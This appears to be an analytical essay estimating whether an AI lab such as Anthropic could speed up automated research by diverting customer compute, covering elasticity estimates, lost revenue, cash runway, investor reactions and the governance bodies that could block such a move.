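The example leaves out human researchers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu model total labor as the number of people plus the number of AI workers. If people do half of a lab's research work, multiplying AI labor by 3.7 multiplies total labor by only 2.35. Research input then grows by a factor of 1.40 at an elasticity of 0.5, 1.53 at 1 and 1.60 at 2.

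AI workers may also be unable to replace people on some tasks, however many copies the lab runs. Karthik Tadepalli, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to models in which enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI can do some research tasks and only people can do the others. If AI can do half of the tasks and starts out supplying as much labor as the human staff, multiplying AI labor by 3.7 would multiply research output by 1.68 at his baseline elasticity between tasks, 0.61. Unlimited AI labor would raise output no more than about threefold. The model accounts for limited human labor but not for limited experiments, so a real lab could hit a lower limit.

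The rate of progress may rise by less than research input does. In Whitfill and Wu's model, it depends on research input raised to a power of at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If that power were 0.5, multiplying research input by 1.92 would multiply the rate of progress by 1.39.

The equal weights are probably the least realistic assumption. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab buys its inputs in the cheapest combination, and doubling all of them doubles research input, each input's share of spending tells how much a small increase in it is worth. A lab that spends 10% of its compute on AI labor and 46% on experiments would then value a 1% increase in experiments more than four times as highly as a 1% increase in AI labor. Setting aside training runs and human staff, the weight on AI labor would be 10/56, or 18%. At an elasticity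 of 1, the 27 points would have these effects:

| Where the lab puts the 27 points | Research input |
|---|---|
| All to AI labor | 1.26 times |
| All to experiments | 1.46 times |
| To both, in their existing proportions | 1.48 times |

If equal weights were correct, the lab could move 18 percentage points of its compute from experiments to AI labor, giving each 28%, and multiply its research input by about 1.3 without taking chips from customers. Part of the 1.92 in the earlier example comes from correcting this poor balance. In a takeoff, such an imbalance could appear suddenly, because a new model might make AI workers much more useful before managers had changed the budget. But the lab could then move chips from experiments to its agents without losing revenue.

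Spending shares can also be used to account for human staff. Compute made up at least 61% of Anthropic's R&D expense in the first half of 2026, and most of the rest was presumably pay. If Anthropic diverted all its customer compute to R&D, spread it across all R&D uses and kept the same staff, its R&D compute would grow by 51%. Research input would grow by 26% if the elasticity of substitution between compute and people were 0.5, and by 30% if it were 2.6. The increase would be closer to 50% if AI could take over the staff's work, because compute would then supply nearly everything the research needed.

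### Estimates from the labs' own choices

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing became cheaper between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 yearly observations in all. They assume that each lab chose the cheapest combination of people and compute for the research it wanted to do. The amount of compute per employee should then depend on wages relative to the price of compute:

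ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant for each lab

If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to wages and labs respond by using 2% more of it per employee, the elasticity is 2. Whitfill and Wu estimate 2.58. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages during this period, and labs spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, which makes sense if compute can replace people.

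Whitfill and Wu then tried a different definition of what researchers need. As frontier models grow, an experiment may have to grow with them to be informative. The useful quantity is then the number of experiments a lab can run near the scale of its largest models:

number of experiments = *x* × research compute / training compute

The factor *x* reflects how well small experiments predict large ones. With equal amounts of research and training compute, a lab could run one experiment at full scale, or 1,000 if experiments a thousandth of that size were just as informative. Each such experiment became more expensive even as computing became cheaper, because frontier models grew quickly. With this definition, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that more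 labor is useless without more experiments.

| Data or method | Elasticity with total research compute | Elasticity with frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for feedback between wages and compute use | 2.77 | 0.13 |

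The estimates for total research compute are less stable across these checks than Whitfill and Wu suggest when they call the results qualitatively similar to their main ones. With a different calculation of compute prices, the elasticity falls to 0.89, which would make labor and compute mild complements. For 2020 onward, the estimate is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which doesn't rule out a value below 1.

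The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu applied a single ratio to every lab in every year, based on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. But Epoch AI's figures suggest that OpenAI used about nine times as much R&D compute for other work as for final training runs. The same error every year wouldn't affect the elasticity, but a change in the ratio over time would.

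Using one ratio throughout especially undermines the estimate based on frontier-scale experiments. It assumes that the number of these experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs the estimate is meant to compare. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the close fit to the data is weak evidence.

The method also assumes that the labs freely chose their mix of people and compute. They may have wanted more top researchers than they could hire, and some got part of their compute through investment deals with cloud companies. In that case, the mix would be weak evidence of how well one replaces the other. The headcounts include product and operations staff as well as researchers.

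Other evidence gives some support to the idea that experiments must be large. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others finding that pre-training algorithms improve by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the frontier but only 1.5 at small scale. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that some innovations, including the transformer design behind modern language models, save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. A lab that tested such ideas only in small models could underestimate or miss them. But these findings don't establish that experiments must grow as fast as the largest model, which is what Whitfill and Wu's alternative definition assumes.

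The two estimates imply opposite uses for the diverted chips. At an elasticity of 2.58, with equal weights, 3.7 times the AI labor would raise research input about 2.2 times. If the elasticity is near zero and experiments are already scarce, the additional AI workers would be wasted, and the lab should use the chips for experiments. It should also not use them to train a much bigger model, because doubling the size of the largest run would halve the number of frontier-scale experiments it could run.

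### What better data could settle

Cunningham and colleagues call the findings on elasticity inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu are among the co-authors, so this is partly a judgment on their own work. They also say that no data are available on how much of their R&D spending labs devote to running AI workers.

That share would help show how much research improves when AI does. Cunningham and colleagues model the amount of AI labor as

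AI labor = inference compute × *C*^γ

where *C* is the exponential of the model's score on the capabilities index. Older studies of the trade-off between training and inference imply a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3, which means that a model one point better does as much for AI labor as roughly 15–35% more compute. Running 3.7 times as many copies of the current model would then be worth the same as switching to a model 4 to 9 points better. The larger training run described earlier might add 8.5 points with the same number of chips. If the estimates of γ and the effect of training compute are even roughly correct, training a better model could be as useful as running more copies, but the copies would be available immediately.

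By the same model, the gain in research effort from one more point is γ times AI labor's share of R&D spending. AI labor would need to make up at least half of R&D spending for the gain to reach the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues say would sustain an acceleration. Their rough estimate of the gain, 9%, would require a share of 30–60%, far above the few percent of R&D compute estimated for Anthropic's agents. The 9% may be too high, because they consider the fourfold speedup behind it very likely an overestimate. The values of γ may be too low for current models. Labs may also have been spending less on AI workers than would be worthwhile, which would fit OpenAI's 100-fold increase.

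A lab couldn't raise the gain from better models just by giving agents more chips. The spending share is informative only if managers base it on what the agents contribute.

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data and assumptions in the debate are less reliable than most people realize. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labor and experimental compute. Because researchers are expensive, a lab could vary the amount of AI labor instead. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

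The survey's answers would have to be very precise. With equal weights, doubling labor alone multiplies research input by 1.33 at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 1.46 at an elasticity of 2, and few managers could tell the difference. Increasing labor tenfold would multiply research input by 1.8 and 4.3 respectively, a difference that an experiment with AI workers might detect.

Better estimates of this elasticity might not settle whether software alone could sustain an acceleration. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the exact value of his elasticity between research tasks would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty about that question, while knowing how fast AI systems are becoming cheaper to run would remove 45%.

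### A one-time gain and a year of new chips

Diversion gives R&D a one-time increase in compute, while new chips add more every year. Anthropic's total spending on compute grew 3.8-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, slightly faster than the 3.4-fold a year that Dean projects for the leading company. At either rate, a lab that kept its current split would get the same gain from new chips in three or four months. Diversion would be worth much more if the supply of chips grew slowly.

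| Growth of total compute per year | Time to multiply R&D compute by 1.40 | Time to multiply R&D compute by 1.51 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8-fold | 3.0 months | 3.7 months |
| 3.4-fold | 3.3 months | 4.0 months |
| 2-fold | 5.8 months | 7.1 months |
| 1.5-fold | 10.0 months | 12.2 months |

Shortages of power or money, or opposition to data centers, could slow growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data center projects that developers canceled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the customers' chips would equal about a year of deliveries.

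Diversion compares more favorably with waiting for AI labor. In Tadepalli's baseline, more efficient software lets a unit of compute do about 2.5 times as much AI work each year. With chips also growing 3.4-fold a year, AI labor would grow about 8.5-fold a year even if its share of compute stayed the same. A lab would get a 3.7-fold increase in about seven months by waiting, or within days or weeks by taking the chips from its customers.

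Diverting compute to research would probably not determine whether a takeoff sustains itself. In the models of Tadepalli and of Whitfill and Wu, that depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, how well AI labor can replace other inputs and how much AI improves through research, not on the amount of compute. More chips would speed up progress at first, but they wouldn't sustain an acceleration that would otherwise fade.

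A gain of 1.5 times is also small compared with some existing gaps between labs. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI doubts that better algorithms and copying can fully make up for a gap that large. In April 2026, it judged that the advantage labs got from running more AI on their own research was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though it expected that to change within a few years. Diverting compute would matter most between labs with similar amounts of it.

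The resulting lead would last longer if the lab could keep buying chips. If diversion multiplied Anthropic's R&D compute by 1.51, but its fleet's growth then fell from 3.8-fold to 2-fold a year, after about seven and a half months it would have less R&D compute than if it had kept serving its customers. If it stopped adding chips altogether, that would happen in less than four months.

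## What the lab would lose in revenue and funding

If a lab moved compute from serving customers to research, its main loss would be sales revenue. In the first half of 2026, each dollar that Anthropic spent on serving paying customers brought in about $6.84. Moving that dollar of compute to research wouldn't reduce what Anthropic owes for the chips, so little would offset the lost revenue. The main saving would be the fees that cloud companies and other partners take for reselling Claude. These fees were about a sixth of revenue, so avoiding them would lower the average loss to about $5.70 per dollar moved.

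### Why the first chips cost less

A lab would first cut compute for the uses that earn the least. It would probably start with free users, who accounted for at most $0.64 billion of Anthropic's compute in that half-year, and subscribers might come next. Kahn reports that business customers who pay by usage provided about $13.1 billion of the half-year's $16.3 billion in revenue. The remaining $3.2 billion came largely from subscriptions, which cost the same however much the subscriber uses Claude. If Anthropic tightened subscribers' usage limits, it would free chips and lose revenue only as people canceled.

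Cutting off customers who pay by usage would cost more, but a lab could raise prices as it reduced supply. How much revenue it kept would depend on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity *e* is constant,

revenue after / revenue before = (volume after / volume before)^(1 − 1/*e*)

If the price elasticity of demand is 2, a lab that halves its sales volume can charge 1.41 times as much, so its revenue falls by 29%. If the elasticity is 1, the price doubles and revenue stays the same.

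| Elasticity | Price after halving sales | Revenue lost, volume cut by 25% | Revenue lost, volume cut by 50% | Revenue lost, volume cut by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 times | none | none | none |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 13% | 29% | 68% |
| 5 | 1.15 times | 21% | 43% | 84% |
| Unlimited | unchanged | 25% | 50% | 90% |

At an elasticity of 2, Anthropic would have lost $4.8 billion of revenue over the half-year if it had moved all of the compute that served free users and half of the compute that served paying customers, up to $1.83 billion in total. That is about $2.60 of lost revenue for each dollar of compute moved.

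Anthropic's margin gives a rough idea of the real elasticity. If a company sets its price to maximize current profit, its margin on the last unit sold equals 1/*e*. A gross margin of 85% implies an elasticity of about 1.2, at which halving sales would reduce revenue by only about 10%. The true elasticity is probably higher, because this calculation counts only the accounting cost of using a chip. Anthropic is short of chips, so serving one customer also means giving up another customer or some research. If this raised the full cost to half the price, the elasticity would be 2.

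Competition also makes it harder for a lab to raise prices. The Chinese company Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Open models, which anyone can download and run, processed more than half of the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August 2026, up from 13% in April. But Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money spent on the platform, which means many customers were willing to pay more for Claude.

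The loss would probably grow over time. A business that has built Claude into its software may accept a higher price for a few months while it tests a replacement, then leave. A lab that expected a short takeoff could therefore lose less than the long-run elasticity implies. The lab would still have to honor its contracts. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been moving large customers to multi-year deals with guaranteed minimum spending and discounted prices. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, which is less than it took in during the second quarter.

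### How long the money would last

Anthropic has little operating profit to absorb lost sales. Lucas Wyland Walter, a software entrepreneur quoted in Observer, calculates that about 4% more revenue would have eliminated the company's operating loss for the first nine months of 2026. By the same arithmetic, 4% less revenue would have doubled it.

But Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* and Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth*. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) gives the same figure for the end of June, so the balance seems to have changed little over the third quarter. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* puts the balance at only $20.28 billion at the end of 2025. Most of the increase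 must have come from investors, because Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion.

Observer puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year ending September 30, 2027. If Anthropic had no sales and no other costs, its September cash would last

$132 billion / $70.7 billion per year ≈ 1.87 years

or about 22 months. Other costs shorten this. Digitec gives total operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the third quarter. Subtracting $9.9 billion of compute, the $2.0 billion donation charge and an estimated $2.8 billion of partner fees leaves about $2.8 billion, much of it presumably pay. At that rate, other costs would add $11 billion a year, and the cash would last about 19 months.

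Anthropic has since raised much more. On November 18, it and its founders sold 980 million shares at $83 each for $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The company received about $79.4 billion and the founders received the rest, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Business partners bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The banks managing the offering also had an option to buy up to 147 million more shares, worth $12.2 billion, according to Moran's (2026) *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*.

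These three amounts add up to $117.6 billion. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after fees, which would require the banks to use nearly all of their option. Some of this money replaces financing that Anthropic could have requested later. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, and its conditional commitment to provide more fell from $20 billion to $10 billion.

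Adding $117 billion to the September balance gives $249 billion. The table gives estimates of how long each amount would last if costs stayed at $82 billion a year and revenue started at the third quarter's pace of $68 billion a year, with a sixth of revenue deducted for partner fees.

| Sales after diversion | Cash used per year | $132 billion lasts | $249 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $82 billion | 19 months | 36 months |
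| Half the volume, prices unchanged | $54 billion | 29 months | 56 months |
| Half the volume, elasticity of 2 | $42 billion | 38 months | 71 months |

The longer periods are overestimates because Anthropic's payments will probably rise. About $830 billion of its commitments fall due after September 2027, some as late as 2045. If Anthropic had no sales and its payments doubled to $141 billion in the second year, the $249 billion would last about 25 months instead of 36.

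The commitments also leave out compute that Anthropic hasn't ordered yet, and another $150–175 billion of expected payments under deals without fixed dollar amounts, according to the National Law Review. Most of that money would go toward Google's chips.

Anthropic could reduce some payments. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the commitments is subject to conditions or termination rights. Canceling its SpaceX leases in 2027 would save Anthropic about $37 billion a year, but the company would lose chips it wanted for research.

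But the $70.7 billion would pay for a growing fleet of chips. Anthropic's compute spending ran at an annual rate of $39 billion in the third quarter, so even without customers it would receive many new chips over the following year.

Without customer revenue, OpenAI would run short of money sooner. The Information reported that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026 even with that revenue, and The Decoder reported that the company had added $111 billion to its forecast of future cash burn. In March, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That money would last 33 months at $45 billion a year, or about 17 months if OpenAI also gave up revenue of $40 billion a year, its pace in the third quarter. Both estimates are generous, because OpenAI has presumably spent some of the money already and its costs are rising.

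Anthropic could therefore fund a takeoff of about a year mostly from its own cash. OpenAI would probably have to raise more money from investors during the takeoff or divert less compute from customers at first.

### Investors, suppliers and customers

Investors would also revalue a lab that lost sales, which the runway estimates don't account for. The offering price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annual revenue at the third quarter's pace. If that multiple held, losing 29% of revenue would reduce the company's value by about $440 billion. To raise $50 billion, Anthropic would then have to sell 4.7% of the company instead of 3.3%. Existing owners would be diluted more, but Anthropic could still raise the money.

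The multiple probably wouldn't hold, because investors who pay 22 times revenue expect a lot of growth. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic's valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October, while its sales growth slowed. Its sales were still rising quickly during that period, so a deliberate cut in sales could cause a much larger drop.

That drop would also affect researchers, because Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares. Hindustan Times reports that the company has 1.77 billion stock options outstanding and has set aside up to 2.95 billion shares for a new equity plan. If the shares lost much of their value, Anthropic might have to offer more shares or more cash to keep the people who direct its AI agents.

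Lenders would also become more cautious. Anthropic warns that slower growth could strain its finances and raise its risk of default under its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Its credit is already weaker than its cash balance suggests. Digitec reports that the investment company Blackstone expects rating agencies to rate Anthropic BB+, one step below investment grade, which would raise the interest it pays.

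Some suppliers are also lenders and shareholders. Broadcom has about $161 billion of equipment leases with Anthropic, offers to lend it money for the payments, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November. If Anthropic's sales collapsed, Broadcom could lose on the leases, loans and shares at once, so it might demand stricter terms before lending more. Yeni Şafak reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a similar chain of losses across the industry, with falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay and promised revenue that never arrives.

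Observer reports that Anthropic's qualifying customers, excluding those on fixed-price consumer plans, spent about nine times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as the same customers had a year earlier. A lab that cut off a customer whose spending was growing this quickly could lose much more revenue over the following year than the customer's latest bill suggests.

Many customers would probably go to OpenAI. Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what US businesses spend on direct access to language models and OpenAI receives 31%. But customers switch quickly in both directions. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from its newest models, so a lab that came out of a takeoff with a much better model could win many customers back. It would have more trouble winning back those that had signed long contracts elsewhere or no longer trusted it to keep its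 service running.

The lab would also learn less from customers. When a programmer rejects Claude's code or asks it to try again, the exchange shows where the model fails, and Anthropic may be able to train on it if the customer's terms allow. Anthropic's own agents would still produce plenty of records, but mostly about software and AI research, with little about accounting or medicine. Losing customer data would probably harm the lab's later products more than its automated research.

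### Raising money on research progress

A lab that was visibly close to automating its own research might find it easier to raise money, even if its sales were falling. Investors would be buying a share of what the research eventually produced, and if they expected enough from it, a year of lost revenue would matter little to them.

Anthropic's share offering gives this argument some support. In its filing published on November 2, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, as Rijo reports. Just over two weeks later, investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as it was offering, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. The Nasdaq 100 index of large, mostly technology companies had fallen 4.4% over the preceding week. Anthropic sold 980 million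 shares instead of the planned 825 million, at $83 each, above its advertised range of $70 to $78.

However, these buyers also saw revenue 13 times as high as a year earlier, so their enthusiasm doesn't show what they would pay for research progress alone. The fall in Anthropic's valuation between August and October is slightly better evidence. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported rapid progress in automating their research. If investors had cared mainly about automated research, this news should have raised the valuation, but it fell as sales growth slowed. Other causes may have contributed, including a broader decline in AI stocks and Dario Amodei's call in September for slower development.

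Investors' opinions also changed quickly after the offering. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, valuing the company at about $2 trillion, and closed at $88.91 the next day. Moran quotes Gavin Ezekowitz, an investment manager, who thinks the market may be moving from "compute at any cost" to judging companies by what their compute achieves. A lab with an automated researcher might pass that test, but only if it showed results that investors could recognize.

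Suppliers might be the most willing to finance a lab that had stopped selling to customers, because a lab that moved its compute to research would still need their products. Nvidia bought $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in the private sale, and Google and Broadcom also bought shares. All three supply chips or equipment that Anthropic uses. Suppliers would have less reason to help if they doubted that the lab could ever pay them.

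The evidence from 2026 shows that investors will accept large losses at a lab whose sales are growing fast. OpenAI raised its $122 billion in a year when it forecast $30 billion of revenue. Neither OpenAI's fundraising nor Anthropic's shows how investors would respond if a lab deliberately let its sales fall. That matters less to Anthropic now, because its new shareholders can sell their shares to other investors but can't take back the money the company has already received. A lab thinking of diverting compute from customers would do best to raise money first.

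### Who could decide on the move or block it

Anthropic's management could probably begin diverting compute without a shareholder vote, because dividing compute is part of running the company. Shareholders who objected would have difficulty forcing a reversal. Anthropic says its seven co-founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each continuing founder gets one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a simple majority decides, four founders voting together could outvote all the public shareholders.

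Public shareholders could still sell their shares. Anthropic will have to publish quarterly results, so they would learn of a large fall in revenue within months, and a lower share price would make later fundraising more expensive. Amodei said after the offering that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to make its systems safe and "will not bend to either business or political pressure". He was promising caution, but the same protection from shareholders would help managers who wanted to give up sales to speed up research.

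Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warns investors it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for that purpose. This could help directors defend a large loss of revenue. But they would also have to consider the people a faster takeoff might endanger, so they would need a reason to think speeding up research served the public.

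The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that Anthropic created to protect its mission, has more power than public shareholders to block such a decision because it can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. It can't dismiss Amodei directly, but a board majority it had chosen could presumably dismiss him or order him to stop. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, so they would have more reason to worry about the risks of a takeoff than about lost sales.

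The Trust might act too slowly. Management could move chips within hours or days, while the Trust would have to learn about the move, judge it and perhaps replace directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell as the current members of the board's safety and risk committee. If management informed that committee early, the board could intervene before the research had gone far. But Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The Trust's power to block diversion would therefore be weakest when founders and staff agreed. He also thinks the Trust looks designed more for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

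The companies that supply Anthropic have more influence through their contracts than through their shares, which generally carry no votes. Google could withhold its remaining $10 billion if Anthropic failed to meet the conditions, and SpaceX could end its leases in 2027. The cloud companies that resell Claude, some of which also supply Anthropic's chips, would lose fees if Anthropic withdrew Claude from their customers. Even if its founders could ignore other shareholders, Anthropic would need its suppliers' cooperation to keep adding compute for research.
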